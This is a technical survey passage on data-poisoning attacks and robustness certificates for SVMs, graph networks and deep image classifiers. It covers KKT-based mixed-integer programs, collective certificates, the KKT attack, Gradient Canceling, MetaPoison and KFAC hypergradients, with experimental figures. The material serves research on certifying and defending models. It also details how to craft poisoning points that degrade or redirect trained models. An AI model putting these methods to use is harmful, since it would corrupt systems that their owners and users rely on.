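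An upper bound on the loss gives only a weak guarantee on accuracy. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so a clean loss of at most 73.8 limits the number of misclassified examples to 106 of the 205 clean training examples in the breast-cancer data. This guarantees an accuracy of only 48%, whereas the local attacks with the same budget lowered test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee is even weaker for the other seven datasets.

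## When can the reformulated problem be solved exactly?

SCIP never closed the optimality gap for Costa and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker chooses continuous features. Sabanayagam and colleagues apply the KKT substitution to an attacker who can only flip labels. This attacker has fewer options, and the resulting problem can be solved exactly. They use it for defence, to prove that no successful attack exists.

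Such a proof, called a *certificate*, guarantees that no poisoning within a stated budget changes a given prediction. A certification method is *exact* if every prediction without a certificate is vulnerable to some attack within the budget. With an *incomplete* method, a missing certificate may only mean that a bound was too loose. One model may therefore seem less robust than another merely because its bounds are looser.

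### Turning the attack into a mixed-integer linear program

Suppose there are $m$ training examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and the attacker may flip at most $B$ labels. The learner is an SVM without a bias, in the dual form introduced earlier. For a test input $t$, the trained model gives the score

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^m \tilde y_i\,\lambda_i\,Q_{ti},$$

and the sign of the score is the predicted class. As before, the $\tilde y_i$ are the labels after the attack, the $\lambda_i$ are the learner's variables (each between 0 and $C$), and $Q_{ti}$ is the similarity of $t$ to training example $i$. If $\hat p_t$ is the score without an attack, the attacker solves

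$$\min_{\tilde y,\,\lambda}\; \operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\, p_t \quad \text{subject to at most } B \text{ flips, where } \lambda \text{ solves the SVM dual for the labels } \tilde y .$$

If the minimum is positive, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. If it is negative, the minimising labels are a successful attack. (Sabanayagam and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as a misclassification.)

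The dual is convex and satisfies Slater's condition for every labelling, since $\lambda_i = C/2$ lies strictly between the limits, so the KKT conditions given earlier preserve the global optima:

$$\sum_j \tilde y_i\,\tilde y_j\,\lambda_j\,Q_{ij} - 1 - u_i + v_i = 0, \qquad u_i\lambda_i = 0, \qquad v_i(C - \lambda_i) = 0,$$

together with the limits on $\lambda_i$ and the requirement that $u_i$ and $v_i$ be non-negative. These equations and the objective contain several kinds of product, but all of them have an exact linear form.

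Each label is written as $\tilde y_i = 2b_i - 1$, where $b_i$ is 0 or 1. The budget of $B$ flips becomes $\sum_i (1 - y_i\tilde y_i) \le 2B$, because a flipped label adds 2 to the sum and an unchanged one adds 0.

The product $\tilde y_i\lambda_i$ gets its own variable $z_i$, with the constraints

$$-\lambda_i \le z_i \le \lambda_i, \qquad \lambda_i - C(1 - \tilde y_i) \le z_i \le C(1 + \tilde y_i) - \lambda_i .$$

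Suppose $C = 1$ and $\lambda_i = 0.4$. If $\tilde y_i = -1$, the first pair of inequalities allows values from $-0.4$ to $0.4$ and the second allows values from $-1.6$ to $-0.4$, so $z_i$ must be $-0.4$. If $\tilde y_i = 1$, the second pair instead allows values from $0.4$ to $1.6$, so $z_i$ must be $0.4$. In both cases, $z_i$ equals the product $\lambda_i \tilde y_i$.

Stationarity still contains the product $\tilde y_i z_j$. Sabanayagam and colleagues call it $R_{ij}$ and require

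$$|R_{ij} + z_j| \le C(1+\tilde y_i), \qquad |R_{ij} - z_j| \le C(1-\tilde y_i) .$$

Each of these conditions is a pair of linear inequalities. Together they force $R_{ij} = -z_j$ when the label is $-1$ and $R_{ij} = z_j$ when it is 1. This adds $m^2$ variables, but they are continuous and therefore add relatively little to the solving time. Stationarity is now the linear equation $\sum_j R_{ij}Q_{ij} - 1 - u_i + v_i = 0$.

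The complementarity conditions need two yes-or-no switches per example, $s_i$ and $t_i$:

$$u_i \le M^u_i s_i, \quad \lambda_i \le C(1 - s_i), \qquad v_i \le M^v_i t_i, \quad C - \lambda_i \le C(1 - t_i) .$$

If $s_i = 1$, $\lambda_i$ must be zero and $u_i$ may be positive. If $s_i = 0$, $u_i$ must be zero. The switch $t_i$ does the same for $v_i$ and the upper limit $C$.

The constants $M^u_i$ and $M^v_i$, known as "big-M" constants, play the same role as $M$ in the previous section. Values that are too small could produce a false certificate, and very large ones loosen the solver's relaxations. In this problem the SVM supplies valid constants, because $u_i$ is the amount by which the margin of example $i$ exceeds 1 and $v_i$ is the hinge loss. Since every $\lambda_j$ is at most $C$, the margin lies between $-C\sum_j |Q_{ij}|$ and $C\sum_j |Q_{ij}|$, so it is safe to use

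$$M^u_i = C\sum_j |Q_{ij}| - 1, \qquad M^v_i = C\sum_j |Q_{ij}| + 1 .$$

Complementarity allows slightly smaller values than these, which Sabanayagam and colleagues describe as the tightest possible. If $u_i$ is positive, then $\lambda_i = 0$ and example $i$ contributes nothing to its own margin, so one can omit the term $j = i$ from $M^u_i$.

The result is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. The MILP has the same optimal value as the original bilevel problem.

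### Why yes-or-no labels make this possible

The inequalities for $z_i$ and $R_{ij}$ are McCormick envelopes, which are exact whenever one of the two factors is at an end of its range. A label always is, because it can only be $-1$ or 1. If the attacker could set a label to 0, the constraints with $C = 1$ and $\lambda_i = 0.4$ would allow $z_i$ to be anything from $-0.4$ to 0.4, although the true product would be 0.

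A solver first allows fractional labels because it can solve the resulting relaxation quickly. It then branches on a label, setting it to $-1$ in one branch and 1 in the other, which completely removes the relaxation error for that label. Splitting the range of a poisoned feature only reduces the error.

The KKT substitution gives the optimistic version of the problem, which is the safe one for a certificate. In the earlier two-example SVM with many optimal biases, a pessimistic analysis could certify a prediction that changes when the training software returns a different bias. The optimistic analysis would withhold the certificate. For an SVM without a bias, the two analyses agree because every optimal $\lambda$ gives the same prediction.

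### The neural tangent kernel

Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the linear SVM's similarity with one that makes the SVM equivalent to a very wide neural network.

A neural network computes a score $f_\theta(x)$ from an input $x$ and a long list of parameters $\theta$. When training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the score on one example, the scores on other examples change too. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way:

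$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j) \,\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$ measures how sensitive the score on $x_i$ is to each parameter, and the expectation is over the parameters' random initial values. A large positive $Q_{ij}$ means that a step that raises the score on $x_j$ also raises the score on $x_i$. For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, the gradient is $x$, so the NTK is the dot product $x_i^\top x_j$.

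These gradients change during training in a small network, but in a very wide one each parameter has to move only a little, so the gradients stay almost constant and the network behaves like a linear model with the gradients as its features. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) shows that the kernels of several common graph networks become constant as the width goes to infinity. Training such a network with the hinge loss and a penalty on its output weights then gives the same predictions as an SVM that uses the NTK. The SVM's training problem is convex, unlike the network's, so the KKT conditions are enough to identify the trained model.

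The kernel depends only on the inputs and the network's design, so label flips don't affect it. The $Q_{ij}$ in the MILP are therefore still known constants, and the certificate also applies exactly to infinitely wide networks.

For a network whose narrowest layer has width $h$, the difference between its score and the SVM's is at most of the order of $\ln h/\sqrt{h}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $h$ grows. This expression is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. The bound also contains constants that nobody has worked out, so we can't yet calculate how wide a particular network needs to be. If the SVM's worst-case score is barely above zero, a finite network might still change its prediction.

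### Certifying predictions separately or together

The MILP has three yes-or-no variables per label, $b_i$, $s_i$ and $t_i$, so $3m$ in total. Solving it can take exponentially long in the worst case, so it is best suited to tasks with few labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on graphs, such as collections of research papers linked by citations. A *graph neural network* classifies each paper, or *node*, using the features of that paper and of those linked to it. The Cora-MLb dataset has 1,245 nodes in two classes, but only 20 nodes, 10 per class, have labels for training. A 5% budget therefore allows one flip, and a 20% budget allows four. The other graphs also have 10 labelled nodes per class, except Citeseer, which has 20.

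They first certified each prediction separately. With one flip, 79.1% of test nodes were both correctly classified and certified for APPNP, a network that spreads information through the graph in a way related to Google's PageRank. The share was 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network, and 22.7% for an ordinary neural network that ignores the links. With four flips, none of the models' predictions were robust.

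A separate certificate for each prediction lets the attacker choose new flips each time. But the learner usually trains once, so the attacker has to choose one set of flips for the whole test set. Suppose there are four test inputs, each resembling a different one of four training examples and none of the others, and flipping a training label changes only the prediction on the matching test input. An attacker who can flip one label can change any one of the four predictions, so none can be certified separately. But no single flip changes more than one prediction, so at least three of the four survive any one-flip attack.

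A *collective certificate* gives the number of predictions that survive the worst single set of flips, without identifying them in advance. In the MILP, each test input $t$ gets a variable $c_t$ that is 1 if its prediction changes, and the attacker maximises the sum of the $c_t$. If the original score was positive, the constraints are

$$-h_t c_t \;\le\; p_t \;\le\; h_t(1 - c_t), \qquad h_t = C\sum_i |Q_{ti}| .$$

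These constraints allow $c_t = 1$ only if the new score is zero or negative. The only difference from solving the separate problems one by one is that all the scores $p_t$ depend on the same labels and the same trained SVM.

On Cora-MLb, Sabanayagam and colleagues certified random samples of 50 test nodes and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the percentage of predictions that no attack within the budget can change. GCN is a standard graph network, SGC is GCN without its non-linear steps, GIN adds up the features of neighbouring nodes, and MLP ignores the links between nodes.

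| Flips among 20 labels | GCN | SGC | APPNP | GIN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 66.0 |
| 2 (10%) | 55.6 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 44.0 |
| 3 (15%) | 46.8 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 (20%) | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 38.8 |
| 5 (25%) | 43.6 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| 6 (30%) | 41.6 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 34.4 |
| 10 (50%) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 |

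For GCN, SGC and APPNP, no prediction could be certified individually against four flips, because for each one there is some set of four flips that changes it. But any single set of four leaves over 40% of the predictions unchanged.

The MLP is clearly less robust than the graph networks at one or two flips. The graph networks mostly differ from one another by less than the variation between runs, and their ranking changes from one dataset to another.

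The percentages hardly fall between four and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues saw similar plateaus on other graphs but left their cause as an open question. One possible explanation is that a few flips can push nearly all predictions into one class, which changes only those that were in the other class. To change the rest, the attacker would have to reverse the classifier, which might require flipping about half the labels. Checking which predictions the worst attacks change would test this explanation.

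#### How far the method scales

A separate certificate took a few seconds to a few minutes on the two-class citation graphs. A collective certificate on Cora-MLb took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases.

With 20 labels, trying every attack that flips at most four of them would probably be faster than solving the collective MILP. There are only 6,196 such attacks, and training an SVM on 20 examples typically takes milliseconds or less. Even trying all 1,048,576 labellings should be manageable. Sabanayagam and colleagues consider exhaustive search infeasible beyond one or two flips, which seems too pessimistic for a dataset of this size.

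The MILP becomes more useful as the number of labels grows. The full Citeseer graph has six classes and 120 labels, so there are about 57 trillion ways to change six labels. The exact certificate for this graph uses one SVM per class and needs 2,165 binary variables, but the solver took only 1 to 30 minutes.

On Citeseer, GCN classified 66% of the test nodes correctly without an attack, but only 10.7% were both correct and certified against one flip, and none against two. For SGC, the figures were 65.3% without an attack, 35.3% with one flip and 9.3% with two.

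Sabanayagam and colleagues also tried a faster, incomplete certificate that lets the attacker choose different flips for each class's SVM. It gave the same results for three of the four networks. For the fourth, SGC, it lowered the figure for one flip only slightly, from 35.3% to 34.7%. On the full Cora-ML graph, where the exact certificate took too long, the incomplete one took about 20 minutes per node.

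### When the attacker changes features

Gosch and colleagues start from the same SVM dual and KKT conditions, but their attacker changes the features of some nodes and keeps the labels fixed. The kernel entries $\tilde Q_{ij}$ vary with the features, so stationarity contains the product $\lambda_j\tilde Q_{ij}$, in which both factors are continuous.

To handle these products, Gosch and colleagues first calculate limits for every kernel entry. Suppose the attacker may change each feature of example $i$ by at most 0.1 and example $j$ has the features $(1, -2)$. The product $x_i^\top x_j$ can then change by at most $0.1 \times (1 + 2) = 0.3$. Applying such limits to the formula for the NTK gives a lower limit $Q^L_{ij}$ and an upper limit $Q^U_{ij}$. A new variable $Z_{ij}$ replaces the product, with the linear constraints

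$$\lambda_j Q^L_{ij} \le Z_{ij} \le \lambda_j Q^U_{ij} .$$

These constraints are exact for a single kernel entry, because every permitted $Z_{ij}$ corresponds to some value between the two limits. But all the entries have to come from the same set of features, and the constraints do not enforce this. Suppose a model has one feature, the clean examples are at 1 and 2, and the attacker can place a poisoning point at any $z$ between $-1$ and 1. Its similarities to the clean examples are $z$ and $2z$, which always have the same sign. The relaxation would still allow the first to be $-1$ and the second to be 2, which is impossible for any poisoning point.

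The resulting certificate is valid but incomplete. A positive minimum means that no permitted change of features alters the prediction, but a negative minimum may come from a combination of kernel entries that no attacker could produce. The MILP needs only $2m$ binary variables because there are no labels to choose.

To see how much this matters, Gosch and colleagues compared the certificate with a gradient attack that differentiates through the SVM's training. When the permitted changes were small, the number of predictions the certificate covered was close to the number that survived the attack, but the gap widened as the changes grew. Part of that gap could also come from the attack, because a gradient method may stop at a local optimum.

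Even so, the method gave useful guarantees when the attacker could make small changes to every labelled node. A certificate against arbitrary replacement of those nodes would be worthless there, because no clean labelled data would remain. The method also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes the test node as well. The only difference is that the limits on the kernel entries for that node are wider.

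### When strong regularisation makes the problem easy

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, also describe training by its optimality conditions, but they choose $C$ so small that the learner's problem has the same solution for every labelling. Their condition is that

$$C\sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1 \quad \text{for every training example } i .$$

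The left side is the largest margin that example $i$ can have under any labels. If it is at most 1 for every example, raising any $\lambda_i$ never makes the dual objective worse, so the solution is $\lambda_i = C$ for all $i$. The lower-level problem no longer has to be solved, and the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i \tilde y_i Q_{ti}$, a vote in which each training example has a fixed weight.

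The best attack on such a vote is to flip the labels that support the prediction most strongly. Suppose five training examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and $-1$, for a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so it changes the total by twice that amount. Flipping the first label leaves a total of 1, and flipping the first two leaves $-5$. So no single flip can change the prediction, but two can. Finding the best attack requires little more than sorting the contributions, so a solver is unnecessary.

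The same method works for kernel ridge regression, whatever the strength of the penalty, because its predictions are linear in the labels. But kernel ridge regression requires computing and inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

With the SVM version, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some predictions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier method certified none beyond 500. That method splits the training data into many parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. It assumes, often too cautiously, that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips each vote can withstand and combine the results to certify the whole ensemble. With kernel ridge regression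 and a strong penalty, the predictions for half of the correctly classified test images withstood 219 flips when the data was split into 10 parts and 173 when it was split into 1,000.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the infinitely wide network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified has one hidden layer and no non-linear step, so it is essentially a linear classifier. Its inputs are features that a separate network extracted from the photographs without using any labels, so label flips couldn't affect that separate network. The small $C$ also limits how closely the model can fit the data, although accuracy remained competitive in their tests.

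### Encoding the steps of training

KKT conditions describe a model at the minimum of its training objective, but training often stops before it reaches one. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, therefore encode the training steps themselves. If $\theta^{(k)}$ are the parameters after step $k$, every update becomes a constraint:

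$$\theta^{(k)} = \theta^{(k-1)} - \frac{\eta}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(\theta^{(k-1)};\, \tilde x_i, \tilde y_i\big).$$

Here $I_k$ is the batch of examples that the step uses and $\eta$ is the step size. Further constraints define the gradients and the final model's predictions. The attacker's problem is then a single-level optimisation problem, and it doesn't require the training objective to be convex. Any solution is a possible attack, and the solver's dual bound is a valid certificate even if the solver runs out of time.

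The guarantee covers only one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data. The problem also grows with every training step, whereas the size of the KKT conditions doesn't depend on the length of training. When the attacker changes features, the constraints contain products of continuous variables, which Sosnin and colleagues leave the solver to handle by branching. The certificate is therefore exact (within the solver's tolerance) only if the solver finishes.

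The experiments all use a single linear layer and a time limit of one hour. On a dataset of 80 iris flowers, the attacker could replace eight training examples with arbitrary ones, and training took 16 steps. Tighter limits on the variables raised the certified accuracy faster but did little to help find better attacks. A local search that flips labels or swaps poisoned examples, then retrains the model, found strong attacks quickly. Adding it greatly shortened the time needed to prove optimality.

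In another experiment, the attacker flipped labels among 100 points that form two interlocking crescents. The solver proved its attacks optimal for up to five flips. With more flips, it still produced valid certificates but could not close the gap within the hour. For up to about four flips, the local search alone can prove optimality by trying every possibility. There are about 4 million ways to flip at most four of the 100 labels, 79 million to flip at most five, and 1.3 billion to flip at most six.

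## Does the reformulation carry over to neural networks?

The KKT conditions identify the trained model for convex learners and infinitely wide networks, but not for ordinary networks, whose training problems aren't convex. Training may also stop before the gradient reaches zero. Some researchers keep the zero-gradient condition but choose the model in advance. Others drop the condition and describe training by its steps or by the lowest loss it can reach.

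### What goes wrong

Even in a network with one hidden unit, the effect of a poisoning point depends on where training starts. Suppose the network predicts $f(x) = w_2 \max\{0, w_1 x\}$ and trains on the single clean point $(1,1)$ with squared error. If training starts at $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and takes small steps, it reaches weights with $w_1 w_2 = 1$, which fit the point exactly. If it starts at $w_1 = -1$, the hidden unit outputs zero at $x = 1$, both derivatives are zero, and the weights never change. Both final pairs of weights satisfy the stationarity condition. If the attacker adds the point $(2,-2)$, the first network learns a slope of $-0.6$ for positive inputs, but the second still doesn't change.

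The hypergradient formula fails as well. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, point out that training rarely takes a network to an exact minimum. Even at a minimum, the matrix of second derivatives may have no inverse. In the small network, every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits the clean point. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ the matrix is

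$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has no inverse, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the loss unchanged to second order.

The size of the matrix is another obstacle. For a network with a million weights, it has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Solving a linear system iteratively avoids storing the matrix, but *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) notes that the formula still requires training to be very precise, which takes too much computation for a large network.

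Finally, the attacker doesn't know which network the training will produce. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) explain in *MetaPoison* that the result depends on the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples, neither of which the attacker usually controls.

### Choosing the model first

The single-level problem is hard because the data and the weights are both unknown. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, remove half of the difficulty by fixing the weights at a target $w^*$ before looking for data. The clean examples and the penalty then contribute a known vector $g$ to the gradient at $w^*$, and the poisoning points have to cancel it:

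$$\min_{x^p_1, \dots, x^p_q}\; \Big\| g + \sum_{k=1}^q \nabla_w \ell(w^*; x^p_k, y^p_k) \Big\|_2^2 .$$

If the minimum is zero and the learner's objective is strongly convex, training on the combined data produces exactly $w^*$. Koh and colleagues call this method the *KKT attack*. It requires no retraining during the search and no matrix inversion.

The problem simplifies further for the SVM. An example with a margin below 1 contributes $-y^p_k x^p_k$ to the gradient, which is linear in its features. With $w^*$ fixed, the margin is also linear in them, so the bilinear terms disappear. Poisoning points of the same class with margins below 1 can be replaced by copies of their average, because the copies have the same total effect and their margins are also below 1. Two distinct points, one per class, are therefore enough. Once the attacker has decided how many copies of each to add, the problem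 is convex if the permitted features form a convex set. Koh and colleagues try several splits between the two points.

In the earlier ridge regression example (clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, $\alpha = 1$, poisoning points with the answer $-3$), suppose the target slope is $-0.5$. At that slope, half the gradient of the clean objective is $-8$, and a poisoning point at $x$ contributes $(3 - 0.5x)x$, which is at most 4.5. One point therefore can't cancel the $-8$, but two copies at $x = 2$ can, because each contributes 4. Training then gives a slope of exactly $-0.5$ and a clean loss of 11.25.

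The best pair, at $x \approx 2.76$, gives a clean loss of 11.93. The attack missed it because the target was wrong, even though the search for data succeeded completely. Two points cannot reach a more ambitious target of $-0.6$, but minimising the remaining gradient places both at $x = 2.5$, giving a clean loss of 11.87. Koh and colleagues also found in experiments that aiming for an unattainable target sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one.

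The KKT attack therefore lacks the guarantee that a global optimum of the single-level problem would provide. Even if the attacker finds the best data for the target $w^*$, another target might be more harmful. Koh and colleagues generate targets by training on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test examples, and keep the one that leads to the highest test loss. This heuristic provides no upper bound on the damage.

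The KKT attack is fast, though. In a timing test, it reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while gradient ascent took 286 minutes with the help of a graphics processor. It also did more damage in a separate test on the Enron spam emails, where the defender filtered the data before training. With 3% poisoning points, it raised an SVM's test error from 3% to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for gradient ascent.

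### How many points does a target need?

The KKT attack requires the number of poisoning points in advance. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) adds them one at a time instead. The algorithm trains a model on the current data, finds the example on which that model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most, adds that example and repeats. Adding these examples pulls training towards the target because the target has lower loss on them than the current model does.

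For convex losses with a strongly convex penalty, they prove that the greatest difference in loss between the trained model and the target shrinks at least as fast as $\log T / T$, where $T$ is the number of points added. The target has to be attainable, meaning that some training set would produce it. The bound is lower for targets that fit the clean data well. The proof assumes that at every step the attacker can find the example with the greatest difference in loss, which is a convex problem for each class with a linear SVM but not with logistic regression. Unlike Wang and colleagues' convergence proof, it doesn't assume that the attacker's objective is convex in the data.

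Suya and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of points. Let $O(w)$ be the training objective on the clean data. If $q$ poisoning points make $w^*$ optimal, no other model $w$ can have a lower objective on the combined data, so

$$O(w^*) - O(w) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^q \big[\ell(w; x^p_k, y^p_k) - \ell(w^*; x^p_k, y^p_k)\big] \;\le\; q\, \max_{x,y}\big[\ell(w; x,y) - \ell(w^*; x,y)\big].$$

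Dividing by the maximum gives a lower bound on $q$ if the maximum is positive. (The published formula has extra terms because its penalty grows with the dataset.) Any $w$ gives a valid bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others. For the target slope of $-0.5$, comparison with the clean slope of $5/6$ gives only $q \ge 0.09$. Comparison with a slope of $-0.4$ gives $q \ge 1.54$, so at least two points are necessary, and two are enough. The intermediate models that the algorithm trains are natural candidates for $w$.

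In three attacks on an SVM that predicts income from census data, the algorithm used between 1,866 and 2,163 points, 12% to 16% more than the lower bounds. When the task was to tell dogs from fish, it used about twice as many points as the lower bounds. These bounds apply only to the models the attacks produced, so a different model might do the same damage with fewer points.

The KKT attack performed about as well as the algorithm of Suya and colleagues in the SVM experiments that aimed for general damage, but much worse on logistic regression. In one census attack meant to misclassify a group of people with low incomes, accuracy on that group fell to 0.5% with 1,630 poisoning points from Suya and colleagues' algorithm, but stayed at 95.8% with the same number from the KKT attack. Fixing the weights makes the search for poisoning data convex for the SVM but not for logistic regression, where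 a local method can still stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

### Which targets are out of reach?

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a target *reachable* if some set of poisoning points makes the gradient zero there. For logistic regression without a penalty, they show that a single number determines whether a target is reachable.

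Let $t = y\,w^\top x$ be the margin of an example under the target $w$. The inner product of $w$ with the example's gradient is

$$w^\top \nabla_w \ell = \frac{-t}{1 + e^t} .$$

It is positive for misclassified examples and grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative. For correctly classified examples it is negative, but never below about $-0.28$, the value at $t \approx 1.28$. A harmful target misclassifies many clean examples, so their average, $G$, is usually positive. The poisoning points have to cancel it, and each can contribute at most 0.28. If $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoning points per clean example, the target is out of reach whenever

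$$\varepsilon < \tau = \frac{G}{0.28} .$$

If $G$ is positive and the features can take any value, exceeding this threshold is also sufficient, because the attacker can adjust the rest of the gradient without changing the margins. If the features are bounded, the condition is only necessary.

For example, a target that gives every clean example a margin of $-1$ has $G \approx 0.73$, so the attacker needs about 2.6 poisoning points per clean example. If all the weights are divided by 10, every clean example is still misclassified, but the margins become $-0.1$ and the threshold falls to 0.19. The threshold therefore measures how many poisoning points the attacker needs to produce particular weights, not a particular error rate.

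Least squares has no such threshold if the attacker can choose both features and answers freely, because a single point can then contribute any gradient. The ridge example had a limit of 4.5 only because the answer had to be $-3$.

In a neural network, the last layer is a linear model whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. Lu and colleagues apply their condition to that layer, but the condition is necessary and not sufficient, since the gradient has to be zero for the earlier layers too. Even if the gradient is zero in every layer, training may not end at the target. Training that stops early can also end at a target that fails the condition, because the gradient doesn't have to be zero where it stops.

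#### Cancelling gradients in deep networks

To test these ideas, Lu and colleagues generalise the KKT attack to any differentiable loss and call the result *Gradient Canceling*. They create a target by directly altering the weights of a trained network, then use gradient descent on the poisoned features to make the loss gradient at that target as small as possible. They then retrain the network from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The table shows the drop in test accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the drop when the attacker overwrites the weights without using any poisoning points.

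| Task and model | Clean accuracy | Drop, 3 poisoning points per 100 clean | Drop, 100 per 100 clean | Drop, weights overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 92.4% | 23.0 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 99.1% | 9.6 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 13.2 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

The stationarity condition is useful in practice for deep networks such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers, although no theorem guarantees this. A similar drop in accuracy doesn't show that training reached the target weights, because many different networks have the same accuracy.

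The poisoning points could also have pixel values outside the range found in clean images. When Lu and colleagues enforced that range, the drop at the smaller budget shrank from 23 to 11.3 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network.

Lu and colleagues report thresholds for these targets of between 0.98 and 2.48 poisoning points per clean example. They use the formula for two classes, which they find more indicative. For ten classes, their theorem supports a threshold about four times lower, so the reported values are rules of thumb and not proofs that a target is unreachable.

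### Differentiating through training

A network's training may not end at a minimum, but its steps are known operations. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore replace the trained model with the result of $T$ gradient steps,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w O_L(D, w_t),$$

and differentiate that result with respect to the data. This is called *unrolling*. The exact certificates in the previous section encode the same steps for a global solver, whereas unrolling only yields a gradient. If $S_t$ is the derivative of $w_t$ with respect to $D$, the chain rule gives

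$$S_{t+1} = \big(I - \eta\, \nabla^2_{ww} O_L\big) S_t - \eta\, \nabla^2_{wD} O_L .$$

The computed gradient is exact for the chosen starting weights, step size and number of steps, as long as every step is smooth. The loss doesn't have to be convex, and its gradient doesn't have to be zero when training ends.

Liao and colleagues show that if training starts at a minimum and each step shrinks any small deviation from it, the derivative from unrolling $T$ steps converges, as $T$ grows, to the one that the hypergradient formula takes from the implicit function theorem. In the two-point least-squares example at $z = 0.2$, the true rate at which the slope changes with $z$ is 0.518. With $\eta = 0.1$, unrolling one step gives 0.108, two steps give 0.193 and 20 steps give 0.513. Each step removes about a fifth of the remaining error. In a network, the error shrinks much more slowly along the many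 directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

An exact derivative normally requires storing the weights after every training step. Muñoz-González and colleagues saved memory by running the steps backwards and recomputing the weights. They tested the attack on a network with ten hidden units, trained on 100 emails to detect spam. When poisoning points made up about 15% of the training data, the network's error rose to as much as 25%, compared with 30% for linear classifiers.

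Huang and colleagues took up the problem that the attacker can't predict the starting weights. If $s$ stands for all the random choices in training and $F$ for the attacker's loss, the attacker should minimise an average over possible training runs:

$$\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[F(\hat w_s(D))\big] .$$

With neural networks, the follower's response is random, so the problem differs from the bilevel one. Data that are optimal for one training run may fail in the next. Huang and colleagues found that poisoning images fitted to a single network failed to influence newly initialised ones. Their method, MetaPoison, keeps 24 networks at different stages of training, unrolls only two steps in each and averages the gradients. When a network finishes training, it restarts from new random weights.

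Two steps crudely approximate a whole training run of around 100,000 steps. Huang and colleagues argue that the first few steps contain most of the gradient, that numerical errors accumulate over longer runs, and that even an exact gradient would fit the data too closely to one run. MetaPoison was the first method to poison networks trained from scratch using correctly labelled images with imperceptible changes. It is not guaranteed to find even a local optimum of the averaged problem.

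### Approximating the second derivatives

Liao and colleagues return to the hypergradient formula and solve its linear system with little enough computation for large networks. The crudest shortcut replaces the matrix of second derivatives with the identity matrix, which amounts to unrolling a single step. Iterative solvers are more accurate, but they need many iterations when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

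Their alternative is *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (KFAC), which treats each layer separately and approximates its matrix with two small factors, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, whereas the two factors together have 2 million. Adding a small constant to their diagonals, called *damping*, makes the factors invertible.

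In a test on linear regression with 500 weights and 100 examples, the KFAC inverse had a relative error of 0.8%. Ten rounds of conjugate gradient, an iterative solver, gave an error of 7.8%, and using the identity matrix gave 49%. The test favours KFAC because KFAC is exact for this type of model, apart from sampling error. With only 10 weights, three rounds of conjugate gradient were more accurate than KFAC.

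For poisoning, Liao and colleagues added KFAC to TGDA, an earlier attack that uses hypergradients to train a second network, which generates the poisoning points. With a poisoning budget of 3%, the new version was stronger on all three models tested. On a convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over five runs, compared with 2.0 for the original, and took 6.2 hours of computing time instead of 21.5.

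KFAC still gives only an approximate hypergradient, because the matrix is approximate and the weights haven't reached a minimum. The convergence results for strongly convex learners therefore don't apply. The experiments show that the approximation is useful, but they don't measure how close the attacks come to the worst case.

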